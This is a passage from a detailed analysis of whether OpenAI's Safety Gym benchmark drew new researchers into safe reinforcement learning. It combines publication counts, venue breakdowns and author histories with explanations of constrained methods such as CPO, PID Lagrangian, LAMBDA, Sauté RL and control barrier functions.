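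Of the 74 entries up to 2019, 39 date from 2018 and 2019, so the field was already growing quickly when OpenAI released Safety Gym in late November 2019. The number of entries per year barely changed in 2020 and then jumped in 2021, about when papers prompted by the release would start to appear. At least four of the 20 entries for 2020 began too early to be a response. Two appeared at ICLR and AAAI, whose 2020 deadlines fell in September 2019, and the other two had been online as preprints since June and September 2019.

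A more systematic sample shows a similar rise. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) searched six digital libraries for papers from January 2017 to August 2022 that used the phrase "safe reinforcement learning", its abbreviation, or certain terms for risk. They found 418 papers and kept 72 after screening: 2 from 2017, 9 from 2018, 10 from 2019, 14 from 2020, 22 from 2021, and 15 from the first eight months of 2022. The yearly count more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, but the increase was only 12 papers.

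Machine learning conferences were also growing. A July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers every paper accepted at the three main ones, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. These conferences accepted 2,701 papers in 2019, 3,669 in 2020 and 4,674 in 2021. The list by chauncygu includes 7, 9 and 12 papers from their main programmes in those years, or 0.26%, 0.25% and 0.26% of the total. On this evidence, safe reinforcement learning grew at about the same rate as machine learning overall in the two years after Safety Gym came out.

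That result is fragile, because three more papers in 2021 would have raised the share to 0.32%, and a list that depends on one curator and volunteers could easily miss three. The share could also have stayed constant even if newcomers had replaced half of the earlier authors. The figures are evidence against an influx of new people large enough to make the topic grow noticeably faster than the field around it.

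### Machine learning, robotics and control venues

The table sorts the same 177 entries by where they appeared. General AI conferences such as AAAI and IJCAI count as machine learning, and conferences on robot learning and intelligent vehicles count as robotics.

| Type of venue | Up to 2019 | After 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning or AI | 43 | 45 |
| Robotics | 7 | 12 |
| Control | 7 | 12 |
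| Other | 8 | 3 |
| Preprint or no venue | 9 | 31 |
| Total | 74 | 103 |

Among papers with a venue, the machine learning share fell from 66% to 63%, while the combined share of robotics and control rose from 22% to 33%. If Safety Gym had mainly brought machine learning researchers into the field, one might have expected the opposite. But the change could easily be due to chance. Even if the entries were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the robotics and control share would run from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 27.

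The preprints add more uncertainty. Of the 31 from after 2019, 19 date from 2022, the year the list began, when many of those papers had not yet reached a conference. Some later did, such as "Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers", which is listed as both a 2022 preprint and a 2023 ICML paper. The machine learning share after 2019 would be 74% if all 31 had ended up at machine learning venues and 44% if none had.

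The results also depend, to a lesser degree, on how venues are classified and how papers are dated. Learning for Dynamics and Control, a conference founded to bring machine learning and control together, counts as control here. Moving its three papers to machine learning would cut the later share of robotics and control from 33% to 29%. Control journals also publish slowly, so a count by publication year places some control research after Safety Gym even though it was done before. For example, a paper on a predictive safety filter, which replaces an agent's action when that action could lead to an unsafe state, appeared in *Automatica* in 2021 but was posted as a preprint in December 2018.

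Machine learning venues published 43 of the 65 pre-2020 papers that have a venue, beginning with an ICML paper in 1994. Safe reinforcement learning was therefore already an established topic in machine learning as well as in control, and an author who published a Safety Gym paper at NeurIPS in 2021 may have been publishing on safety there for years. A venue can suggest which community an author wanted to reach, but not when the author started working on safety.

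A paper's title also doesn't reliably show its author's field. Five of the 43 earlier machine learning papers have a Lyapunov method, a barrier function or a stability guarantee in their titles. All three come from control theory. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity whose steady fall proves that a system is stable, and a barrier function limits how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe region. Some of these papers came from control researchers writing for a machine learning audience, and others came from machine learning researchers who had borrowed the mathematics.

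One case in the list shows how little a venue can mean. The list gives the same code folder for a paper at the Conference on Decision and Control in 2016, the misdated NeurIPS paper, and a paper at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2018. Felix Berkenkamp, who wrote his doctoral thesis on safe exploration at ETH Zurich, is an author of all three, so one researcher's line of work falls into three rows of the table.

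Counting papers by venue can understate the share written by control groups. Suppose control groups wrote 30 of 100 papers and sent half to machine learning venues and half to control or robotics venues, while machine learning groups wrote the other 70 and sent 10% to control or robotics venues. Control and robotics venues would then have published 22 of the papers, although control groups wrote 30.

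| Authors | Machine learning venue | Control or robotics venue |
|---|---|---|
| Control groups | 15 | 15 |
| Machine learning groups | 63 | 7 |

In this example, 22 of the 100 papers appear at control and robotics venues, so counting by venue would give control groups a 22% share when their true share is 30%. Nearly one in five of the 78 papers at machine learning venues would come from a control group. Machine learning conferences are prestigious and publish quickly, so control groups probably send more papers to them than machine learning groups send to control and robotics venues. If so, the 33% in the real table is more likely to understate the role of control and robotics groups than to overstate it.

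All of this describes the field in which Safety Gym's users worked. Papers that ran Safety Gym may have a different mix of venues, because many of the listed papers prove theorems about small abstract problems and did not need a simulated robot. The list includes Safety Gym among its three single-agent benchmarks, and for CPO code it links to a copy of the baseline algorithms that OpenAI released with Safety Gym. Its benchmarks do not include safe-control-gym, which suggests that the curator approached the subject more from machine learning than from control.

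### Where reviewers place the topic

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used a much wider definition of safety. On 1 November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or training. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following references from 11 influential works. They then excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motivation, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383 papers.

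They then mapped which terms tended to occur together in titles and abstracts, using terms that appeared at least ten times. The terms fell into four clusters: people and society, with words about trust and accountability; safe reinforcement learning; supervised learning; and attacks on neural networks. Research in the reinforcement learning cluster dealt with controlling agents under constraints, mostly in simulation, and focused on well-defined mathematical problems such as stability, convergence and constraint satisfaction. They argue that this research mirrors control theory and systems engineering.

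The map shows a real resemblance in vocabulary, but it would look the same whether control engineers brought their terms with them or machine learning researchers learned them from textbooks. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also had a thesis to support, that AI safety is continuous with older safety engineering and much broader than concern about existential risk. They recorded every author's affiliation, which could show more about who did the research, but they report no breakdown by affiliation.

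Their one observation about motives is that earlier research on training safer agents mostly addressed technical and computational problems in reinforcement learning, while recent studies have also taken up value alignment. This fits a field that began outside the alignment community. However, they give no count to support the observation, and their search would have missed any paper on constrained decision processes that didn't use one of the three safety words.

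The 72 safe reinforcement learning papers that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues reviewed contain 168 experiments. The reviewers divided these among engineering, economics, medicine, computer science and toy problems, their term for small test cases such as grids. Robot control was the most common type, with 62 experiments in 22 papers. Grid worlds, in which an agent moves between squares, came second with 42 experiments but appeared in more papers (26). Most of the grid worlds were used in only one study. Safety Gym was available for almost half of the period under review, but in this sample it had not replaced researchers' practice of inventing their own tests.

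Eighteen of the 72 papers used constraints of the kind Safety Gym measures, more than used any other approach. Their experiments covered toy problems in ten papers, engineering in ten, computer science in two, and economics or medicine in none. Economics papers that dealt with risk mostly studied random changes, such as those in asset prices. So Safety Gym was readily useful to researchers who already thought of safety as keeping a robot or a simulated agent within limits. Fifty-eight of the 72 papers stayed within a single domain, and there is little sign here that people from finance or medicine took up the robotics version of the problem.

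The review is limited as evidence about Safety Gym because it included only papers from AI-related venues, which excluded some control research. It also lists Stooke and colleagues' Safety Gym experiments under OpenAI Gym, a general toolkit for reinforcement learning, so its categories can't show how many of the 22 robot control papers used Safety Gym.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers a much larger sample but examines each paper only briefly. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at the three conferences by their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers.

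| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (before NeurIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as safety | 9 | 26 | 31 | 48 | 101 | 370 | 744 | 999 |
| All accepted | 2,701 | 3,669 | 4,674 | 4,998 | 6,619 | 8,905 | 12,249 | 11,979 |
| Safety share | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 8.3% |

Most of this growth came after 2023, when large language models had become the main subject of safety research, and it would be wrong to credit any of it to Safety Gym, a robot benchmark from 2019. The table probably doesn't include much research on Safety Gym. The model sorted safety papers into 17 subfields, the largest being interpretability with 657 papers, and none is named constrained reinforcement learning or safe exploration. One subfield, with nine papers, is called "control", but in AI safety that word usually means containing AI systems that may be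 working against their operators, not control engineering.

Safe reinforcement learning papers are more likely to be in the classes outside safety. The safety class covers frontier AI and misalignment, which poorly describes a method for keeping a simulated car away from vases. One other class covers truthfulness, reliability and explainability, and another covers general capabilities. The list by chauncygu has seven safe reinforcement learning papers from these conferences in 2019, while the model found only nine safety papers of any kind. Unless safe reinforcement learning made up nearly all of AI safety that year, the model must have put several of the seven elsewhere. The study's rubric is public, as is a searchable list of the 2,328 papers with the model's reasoning, so looking up a few dozen papers that used Safety Gym would show where the model put them. The study reports no test of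 the model against human readers, and it describes the border between safety and the neighbouring classes as inherently fuzzy.

If the usual definition of AI safety excludes most constrained reinforcement learning, whether Safety Gym brought people into "AI safety" depends partly on the definition. A machine learning researcher who switched to constrained methods in 2020 would be a newcomer to safety as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use the term, but might not appear in the LessWrong data.

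The post also traces which safety papers had links to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. Five of the nine papers from 2019 did, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text could be retrieved. The post concludes that most of the growth comes from researchers outside the established safety groups. This is the closest published evidence that safety research draws in outsiders. The method relies on a fixed list of organisations and misses an estimated 10% or so of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the change. A larger problem is that it would also count as outside a university laboratory that had worked on safe control for twenty years without money from any of the listed funders.

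## Machine learning groups that used Safety Gym

By November 2019, machine learning researchers had already published a good deal on safety, including most of the ideas that later papers tested on Safety Gym. Whether a Safety Gym user was new to safety depends on this earlier work.

### Safe reinforcement learning before November 2019

In 2015 Javier García and Fernando Fernández published a 44-page survey of safe reinforcement learning in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They divided methods into those that change what the agent optimises, such as by adding a constraint or penalising risk, and those that change how it explores, such as by letting a teacher advise it. That year Haitham Bou Ammar and two colleagues also published a paper on safe policy search at ICML.

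Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) brought constraints into deep reinforcement learning in 2017. At each update it looks for a small change Δ to the weights of the policy network:

maximise g·Δ subject to J_c + b·Δ ≤ d, with the new policy close to the old one

The terms g and b measure how reward and cost change when the weights change slightly. Achiam calls CPO the first general-purpose algorithm for constrained deep reinforcement learning that guarantees the policy will nearly satisfy the constraints at every update. The guarantee depends on a new bound on how much two similar policies can differ in performance.

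Yinlam Chow and colleagues had worked on limiting the worst outcomes instead of the average. In 2018 and 2019 they used Lyapunov functions to keep each policy update within the cost limit. Stooke and colleagues judged that these methods gave mixed gains over the Lagrangian approach and took considerable effort to implement.

Gal Dalal and colleagues left the policy alone and corrected its actions. Their safety layer (2018) learns a linear estimate of how each action will change a safety signal, such as closeness to a wall, and then solves:

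minimise ‖a − π(s)‖² subject to c(s) + g(s)·a ≤ C

The layer outputs the action a nearest to the policy's choice π(s) that keeps the predicted signal within C. For example, if the signal is 0.8, the limit C is 1, and each unit of action adds 0.5 to the signal, the layer reduces a proposed action of 1 to 0.4. Control engineers call such a component a safety filter.

### The background of Safety Gym's authors

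Achiam came to safety from machine learning. His thesis begins with work from 2016 on agents that seek out surprising situations, which is unrelated to safety, and then covers CPO, from 2017. His doctoral supervisors were Abbeel and the control theorist Shankar Sastry. Alex Ray, the first author of the Safety Gym paper, had helped write a well-known 2017 paper on teaching robots from failed attempts. Dario Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. So of the benchmark's three authors, only Achiam had published on constrained reinforcement learning.

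Achiam had also tried to bring people into research in 2018, when he released *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free course on reinforcement learning in general, with short code examples and an essay on becoming a researcher. In the closing chapter of the thesis, he instead complains that most AI safety researchers do not know the concepts that nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers use to manage hazards, and he presents explicit constraints as a partial attempt to close that gap. On this account, Safety Gym was meant at least as much to change how machine learning researchers thought about safety as to increase their number.

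In the acknowledgements, Achiam also thanks Stooke, who wrote the PID paper with him and Abbeel, as a colleague on OpenAI's Safe Exploration team, alongside Ray. Stooke still counts as a switcher, but he was working with the people who built Safety Gym, so his paper isn't evidence that its public release drew in outsiders.

### How the PID Lagrangian method works

The PID paper, published at ICML in 2020, applied a standard technique from control engineering to deep learning. The ordinary multiplier λ accumulates past errors, so it grows while the cost is above the limit and peaks when the cost gets back to the limit. The agent then becomes too cautious, λ shrinks, and the cost rises again. Stooke and colleagues saw this oscillation in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

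Their replacement computes λ afresh in each round of training:

1. Measure the average cost per episode J_c and the excess Δ = J_c − d.
2. Add the excess to a running total, I ← max(0, I + Δ).
3. Measure any rise since the last round, ∂ = max(0, J_c − J_previous).
4. Set λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary method. The agent then updates its policy to increase (J_r − λJ_c)/(1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ prevents a large λ from causing huge changes to the network.

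A simple invented model shows the effect. Suppose the search for reward raises the cost by 10 each round, the penalty lowers it by 100λ, the limit is 25 and K_I is 0.005. The table gives the cost in each round, first with K_P at zero and then at 0.005.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integral only | 25 | 35 | 40 | 37.5 | 28.8 | 18.1 | 10.9 | 10.8 | 17.7 | 27.7 |
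| Integral and proportional | 25 | 35 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 23.8 | 25 | 25.6 |

With the integral term alone, the cost swings between about 11 and 40 and never settles. The proportional term responds to the present excess, so λ is already 0.1 in round 1 instead of 0.05. λ also stops rising in round 3, when the cost first falls, instead of rising through round 4 as it does with the integral term alone. Stooke and colleagues measure violations by summing the cost above the limit during training, which comes to 44 in the first row and 26 in the second. A derivative term with K_D at 0.005 would lower the cost in round 2 to 30, because it reacts to the jump from 25 to 35.

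They tested the method on four Safety Gym environments, with robots ranging from the simple Point to the four-legged Doggo, and did four runs per setting. On Doggo's Button task, the proportional term damped the oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. A large K_I could also damp them, but it made λ swing between extremes and the agent earned less reward. With the proportional term, the agent's reward stayed high over a wide range of K_I, so the method needed less tuning.

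The size of λ also depends on the units of the reward. Stooke and colleagues therefore scaled the cost part of each update by the ratio of the reward gradient to the cost gradient. With this scaling, multiplying all rewards by 10 or by 0.1 made almost no difference to training on the Point robot's Goal task.

"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" claimed a new state of the art on Safety Gym, but tested only four of the 18 constrained environments for that claim. Its constraint limits mostly differ from the standard 25, so the results can't be compared with the averages Ray and colleagues published. The method is still available in OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning code from Peking University, for use with any policy gradient algorithm. The library's documentation gives the paper's correct title but credits CPO's four authors, leaving out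 Stooke, the PID paper's only newcomer.

### Students in established laboratories

Andreas Krause's group at ETH Zurich had published on safe exploration since at least 2015. Its first Safety Gym paper, *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022), introduced a method called LAMBDA at ICLR. The first author, Yarden As, apparently had no publications before the benchmark's release. The team argued that earlier methods needed too many real, possibly harmful, interactions before they became safe.

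A LAMBDA agent learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. Because the model may be wrong, the agent draws several versions that fit the data and simulates the same policy in each. It uses the highest predicted reward, which encourages it to explore, and the highest predicted cost, which makes it cautious. Suppose five versions predict costs of 18, 22, 31, 20 and 24. The average of 23 would meet a limit of 25, but the agent plans for 31, so it changes its behaviour.

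As and colleagues used the six environments that Ray and colleagues had set aside for groups with little computing power, but made the tasks harder by giving the robot only 64-by-64-pixel camera images instead of lidar. Their method, LAMBDA, met the cost limit in all six and, by their account, learned from far less experience than the methods they compared it with. LAMBDA updates its multiplier with the ordinary integral rule, using a step size that may grow during training.

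Two years later, As returned to the problem with Bhavya Sukhija and other colleagues. In *ActSafe* (2024), they point out that LAMBDA, the PID method and similar methods do not ensure safety while the agent is still learning. An ActSafe agent starts with some policies known to be safe. It first explores wherever its model is least certain, but only with policies whose worst plausible cost stays within the limit. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies qualify as safe. The agent starts maximising reward only after this exploration. The proof that it stays safe in every episode, with high probability, assumes a known safe starting point and fairly smooth, predictable dynamics.

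ActSafe had no safety violations while learning two small control problems, a pendulum and a pole on a cart. In the camera-based Safety Gym tasks, every method got 200,000 steps to collect data before safety counted, because a neural network with random initial weights can't yet predict danger. After that, ActSafe broke the safety limit much less than LAMBDA and CPO over ten runs, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. In three new tasks without hints towards the goal, it broke the limit only once and did far better than an agent that explored for reward alone. A warm-up of this length is reasonable if engineers can supervise it, but the safety results leave out the most dangerous part of learning.

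"WCSAC", presented at AAAI in 2021, came from a group at Delft University of Technology with a similar mix of experience. Its first author, Qisong Yang, seems to have been new to research. Its last author, Matthijs Spaan, had published on planning under constraints before 2019. Whether he counts as established depends on whether constrained reinforcement learning includes planning with a known model.

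WCSAC extends Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience, and replaces the limit on average cost with a limit on conditional value at risk. At risk level α, this is the average cost in the worst fraction α of episodes. A policy that incurs a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten and zero in the rest meets the standard limit of 25 on average cost. At α = 0.1, its conditional value at risk is 250, ten times the limit.

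The Delft group tested WCSAC on Safety Gym. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) reuses the fixed-layout environment from those experiments and reports similar performance for its own method. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) uses WCSAC as a baseline on the Point robot. For a fair comparison, it tunes each method to be about equally safe before comparing rewards.

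*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that WCSAC can fail to find any policy that meets the safety limit in complex environments, and suggests that WCSAC's way of approximating risk may be the cause. The paper replaces it with a linear approximation before comparing WCSAC with a new method on Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym.

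### Limits on every episode

Some users wanted to rule out violations altogether. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues argued in *Sauté RL* (ICML 2022) that a 0.99 probability of landing a plane safely may not be enough. Most of them worked for Huawei in Britain. The first author, Aivar Sootla, came from control theory and had published on topics such as simplifying models of complex systems. He was neither a switcher nor an established safety researcher. The last author, Bou Ammar, had published on safe policy search in 2015.

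The method gives the agent a safety budget and shows it how much is left. The remaining budget z starts at the cost limit d and changes at each step according to

z_next = (z − cost) / γ

where γ is a discount factor just below 1, or exactly 1 for a plain running total. The agent observes z along with everything else. If z falls below zero, the normal objective gives way to a large fixed penalty n at every step. With a budget of 25 and no discounting, the robot can touch clutter for 25 steps and must then avoid it for the rest of the episode. A good episode can't make up for a bad one, because the budget starts afresh each time.

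This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. In theory the penalty should be infinite. Sootla and colleagues prove that the solutions approach the ideal one as the penalty grows, but a real agent has to use a finite one and may still exceed its budget. The agent also needs to learn what happens when the budget runs out, usually by running out several times in training. Because the agent observes the budget, the designer can train one policy for a range of budgets.

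Sootla and Bou Ammar followed this up with *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), which cites the Safety Gym paper on five pages. Theorists have also taken up the idea. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends it to tasks that never end and cites both Huawei papers.

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) tried to unite the different strict definitions of safety in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Akifumi Wachi, then at the internet company LINE, was already an established researcher who had published on safe exploration in 2018. His three co-authors were at Osaka University, and the last-listed, Kazumune Hashimoto, had a background in control.

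Their general problem requires the cost at each step h to stay within a limit b_h, which may change over time. Sauté's problem is a special case in which b_h is the remaining budget. To solve the general problem, the agent estimates each action's cost μ, with a margin of error Γ, and may take only actions for which μ + Γ ≤ b_h. For example, if the limit is 0.5 and an action's estimated cost is 0.3, the agent may take that action if the margin is 0.1 but not if the margin is 0.3.

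If no action qualifies, the agent makes an emergency stop, returns to the start and receives a penalty of c/Γ, where Γ is the smallest margin among the available actions. Early in training, when margins are wide, the penalty is small because the stop may have been unnecessary. With c = 1, the penalty is 2 points for a margin of 0.5 and 10 points for a margin of 0.1.

Wachi and colleagues report that the method beat leading algorithms on Safety Gym with no violations, even during training. The result depends heavily on the emergency stop. A simulator can be reset without harm, but a real robot surrounded by hazards may have no safe way to stop. Wachi and colleagues leave that case to future work.

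### A group without an earlier safety record

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who wrote *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, come closest to being the outsiders a benchmark might attract. They worked at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen and at the research arm of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Linrui Zhang, the first author, was probably a newcomer. Dacheng Tao, the last author, had a long record in computer vision and machine learning, but not in safety. The paper appeared at AAAI in 2023.

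Zhang and colleagues' method, the Unrolling Safety Layer, develops Dalal's idea. The policy network proposes an action, and a series of extra steps adjusts it, each in the direction that most reduces the predicted long-run cost. "Unrolling" means treating a solver's steps as layers of the network. They also train the policy itself to be safe, so the extra steps have less to correct. They reimplemented rival algorithms in a toolkit called SafeRL-Kit and judged them by whether they could learn policies with zero cost.

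*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also unrolls a solver and learns its parameters by trial and error, but it keeps the structure of the original optimisation problem, so that engineers can check whether the filter will stay safe.

### Violations that come in clusters

By 2024 some users were questioning what Safety Gym measures. The cost rate, which Ray and colleagues introduced to score safety during training, depends on the number of unsafe steps but not their order. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker argue that one long violation usually does more harm than several short ones. An agent also learns more by briefly crossing the edge of a forbidden area, which shows it where the edge is, than by staying deep inside. The paper gives two example paths with similar total costs, one with up to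 eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with no more than three.

Their alternative is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode τ, they find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, m(τ), and divide it by the episode's length, l(τ). They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes D and average over batches:

EMCC = average over D of max_(τ in D) m(τ)/l(τ)

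A value of 0.2 means that the longest violation lasted a fifth of an episode. The Freiburg group calculates the measure separately for each third of training and averages only the worst tenth of batches. The table shows their results for the Point robot's easier constrained Goal task in Safety Gymnasium, averaged over three runs with a cost limit of 25.

| | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC-LB | WCSAC |
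|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rate | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Final return | −1.57 | −0.36 | 25.73 | 26.41 | −5.09 |
| Final cost | 27.07 | 42.6 | 57.07 | 64.6 | 42.03 |

SAC-LB is the Freiburg group's method, which replaces the multiplier with a smooth barrier near the limit. CPO's cost rate was one-sixth of SAC-Lagrangian's, but its longest violations lasted about twice as long. Five years after Safety Gym's release, none of the five algorithms ended within the cost limit, although three runs with limited tuning may not show any of them at its best.

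Eckel and colleagues do not discuss a flaw in the comparison, which is that CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected at least ten episodes per batch while the three methods based on SAC collected one. The highest of ten values tends to exceed a single value even if the agents behave identically. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance in each episode of a violation that lasts half the episode, and otherwise has no violations. Averaged over the worst tenth of batches, its EMCC is 0.25 with one episode per batch and 0.5 with ten. The difference in episodes per batch could therefore produce the twofold gap between SAC-Lagrangian and CPO on its own.

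The point about clustering is better supported when the batches are the same size. On the Point robot's Circle task, WCSAC had a cost rate of 0.18 and SAC-Lagrangian 0.33, but in the last third of training their EMCC values were 0.64 and 0.21. SAC-Lagrangian was unsafe more often, but for much shorter stretches. But a low EMCC can be misleading. On a simple task of their own, the researchers found that TRPO-Lagrangian scored well because it had learned to take the shortest route through the forbidden area. They recommend reading EMCC together with total cost.

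### Who was new and who came back

The table classifies the first and last authors by what they had published before 21 November 2019. The labels are provisional because they are based on known publications rather than full CVs.

| Work | First author's record | Last author's record | First author's other safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues | Machine learning, not safety | Established | None known |
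| WCSAC | Probably none | Constrained planning | Yes |
| As and colleagues, LAMBDA and ActSafe | Probably none | Established | Yes |
| Sootla and colleagues | Control theory, not safety | Established | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Probably none | Machine learning, not safety | Yes |
| Wachi and colleagues | Established | Control theory | Yes |
| Eckel and colleagues | Probably none | Established on one paper | Too recent to judge |

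Joschka Bödecker, last author on the Freiburg paper, co-wrote a paper in 2018 on safe lane changes for self-driving cars, so he counts as established under the one-paper rule. He would count as a switcher under a stricter rule.

Six of the seven first authors had not worked on safety before. Five were newcomers, and Sootla came from control theory. But on every paper except Zhang's, the first or last author had already worked on safety or constraints. So students in experienced groups often seem to have used Safety Gym to test their methods. However, these are prominent papers, and experienced groups get into ICML and ICLR more easily. Less prominent papers may come from groups like Zhang's more often.

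Most of the newcomers stayed for more than one paper. Yang and his three co-authors published a longer version of their paper in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2022. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) cites both versions. Zhang also published a penalty-based safe learning method in 2022, and As had at least three safety papers by the end of 2024. Stooke, the first author who had most clearly switched to safety from other work, seems to have left. His best-known later papers are about visual representations and agents that learn to play many different games. Students build a thesis from related papers, so their second and third safety papers may reflect the structure of a doctorate more than a lasting commitment to the field.

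## Control, robotics and verification groups that used Safety Gym

Sootla and Hashimoto came to Safety Gym from control theory, where engineers had worked for decades on keeping machines within safe limits. People in that field were already interested in safety, and they had reasons to avoid this benchmark. It measures something weaker than what they try to prove, and it leaves out information that most of their methods need.

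### What engineers could already guarantee

A machine can lose the ability to avoid an accident before the accident happens. Suppose a car drives straight at a wall and can brake at 2 m/s². At speed v it needs v²/4 metres to stop, so at 4 m/s it needs 4 metres. If the wall is 5 metres away, the car can stop in time. If the wall is 3 metres away, the car will hit it even if it brakes immediately.

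Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a way of computing the states from which failure can still be avoided. An engineer first defines a margin l(x), such as the distance to the wall, which is negative only in forbidden states. The value of a state x is then the lowest margin the system will ever reach if the controller does its best and outside disturbances do their worst:

V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the lowest l(x_t) at any future time t

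The controller can keep the system safe forever from any state where V(x) is zero or more. For the car, V = d − v²/4, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed, so when v is 4, V is 1 at 5 metres and −1 at 3 metres. The drawback is computing time. On a grid with 100 points per dimension, the car needs 10,000 points because its state has two dimensions, position and speed, while a system with six dimensions needs a trillion.

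A control barrier function is cheaper to use, but someone has to find one. It is a function B(x) that is zero or more in the safe states and negative outside them. Consider a system whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of work from both control and reinforcement learning, give the simplest condition, which some permitted u must satisfy:

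∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −B(x)

The left side is the rate at which B changes, so the system's maximum speed towards the edge of the safe region falls as it gets closer. If a robot is B metres from a hazard and moves towards it at u metres per second, the condition becomes u ≤ B. The robot can move at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 metres away and up to 0.5 m/s at half a metre, so it never reaches the hazard.

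Either tool can be used to build a safety filter, which picks the safe action closest to the one a learning agent proposes, as Dalal's safety layer does. At 2 metres from the hazard, a filter based on this barrier function cuts a proposed speed of 3 m/s to 2 m/s and leaves 1 m/s unchanged. The filter requires f and g, or at least estimates of them with a bound on the error.

Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2017) improved a controller while maintaining a stability guarantee. They started with a safe controller, a Lyapunov function and a known bound on how abruptly the dynamics could change. The robot collected data where its model was least certain, but only within the region from which the controller could return it to its resting point with high probability. That region grew as the model improved.

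Control researchers had also combined these tools with reinforcement learning before OpenAI released Safety Gym. In 2018 Jaime Fisac and colleagues published a general framework that uses reachability to supervise a learning agent. In 2019 Richard Cheng and colleagues used barrier functions to guide an agent's exploration, and Fisac's group showed how to learn the value V by reinforcement learning instead of computing it on a grid.

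### Growth between 2015 and 2021

In a review first posted in August 2021, Brunke and colleagues from Angela Schoellig's robotics laboratory at the University of Toronto described a steep rise in work on safe robot learning from both the control and reinforcement learning communities over the "last half-decade", or roughly 2016 to 2021. They gave a figure only for reinforcement learning, saying that its literature on safety grew from tens of publications to over a thousand after García and Fernández's 2015 survey.

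Brunke and colleagues don't explain how they counted, and their figure depends heavily on what counts as safe reinforcement learning. A stricter review by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues kept only 72 papers from an overlapping period. There is no figure for the control side. Still, about two-thirds of the period in question came before November 2019, so Safety Gym can't have started the growth in either community.

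The two communities also tested their methods differently. Papers on learning uncertain dynamics, which mostly came from control, used abstract numerical examples. Papers that encouraged safety in reinforcement learning mostly used simulations, many built on MuJoCo, as Safety Gym is. Papers that certified a learned controller also mostly used simulations, but had the largest share of experiments on real robots. Brunke and colleagues complained that much of the work on constrained decision processes was still limited to "rather naive simulated tasks".

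### Within the limit, and in a hazard every time

The review by Brunke and colleagues sorts safety requirements into three levels. At the strongest level, the system satisfies its constraints at every step. At the middle level, it satisfies them with at least some chosen probability. The weakest level only encourages safe behaviour, and includes both ordinary penalties and limits on expected total cost. Safety Gym's standard cost limit of 25 per episode belongs to this weakest level.

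Three hypothetical policies show what the limit permits. The first spends 20 steps of every episode cutting across the corner of a hazard. The second avoids hazards in 19 out of 20 episodes but gets stuck in a hazard for 600 steps in the remaining episode. The third never enters a hazard.

| Policy | Average cost | Episodes with a violation | Meets the limit of 25 | Meets a hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
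| Cuts the corner | 20 | 100% | Yes | No |
| Sometimes gets stuck | 30 | 5% | No | No |
| Stays out | 0 | 0% | Yes | Yes |

Ray and colleagues' ranking places the first policy above the second, although the first enters a hazard in every episode. That makes sense if a hazard is rough ground that wears out the wheels, but not if it is a stairwell, because the first policy would then destroy a robot in every episode.

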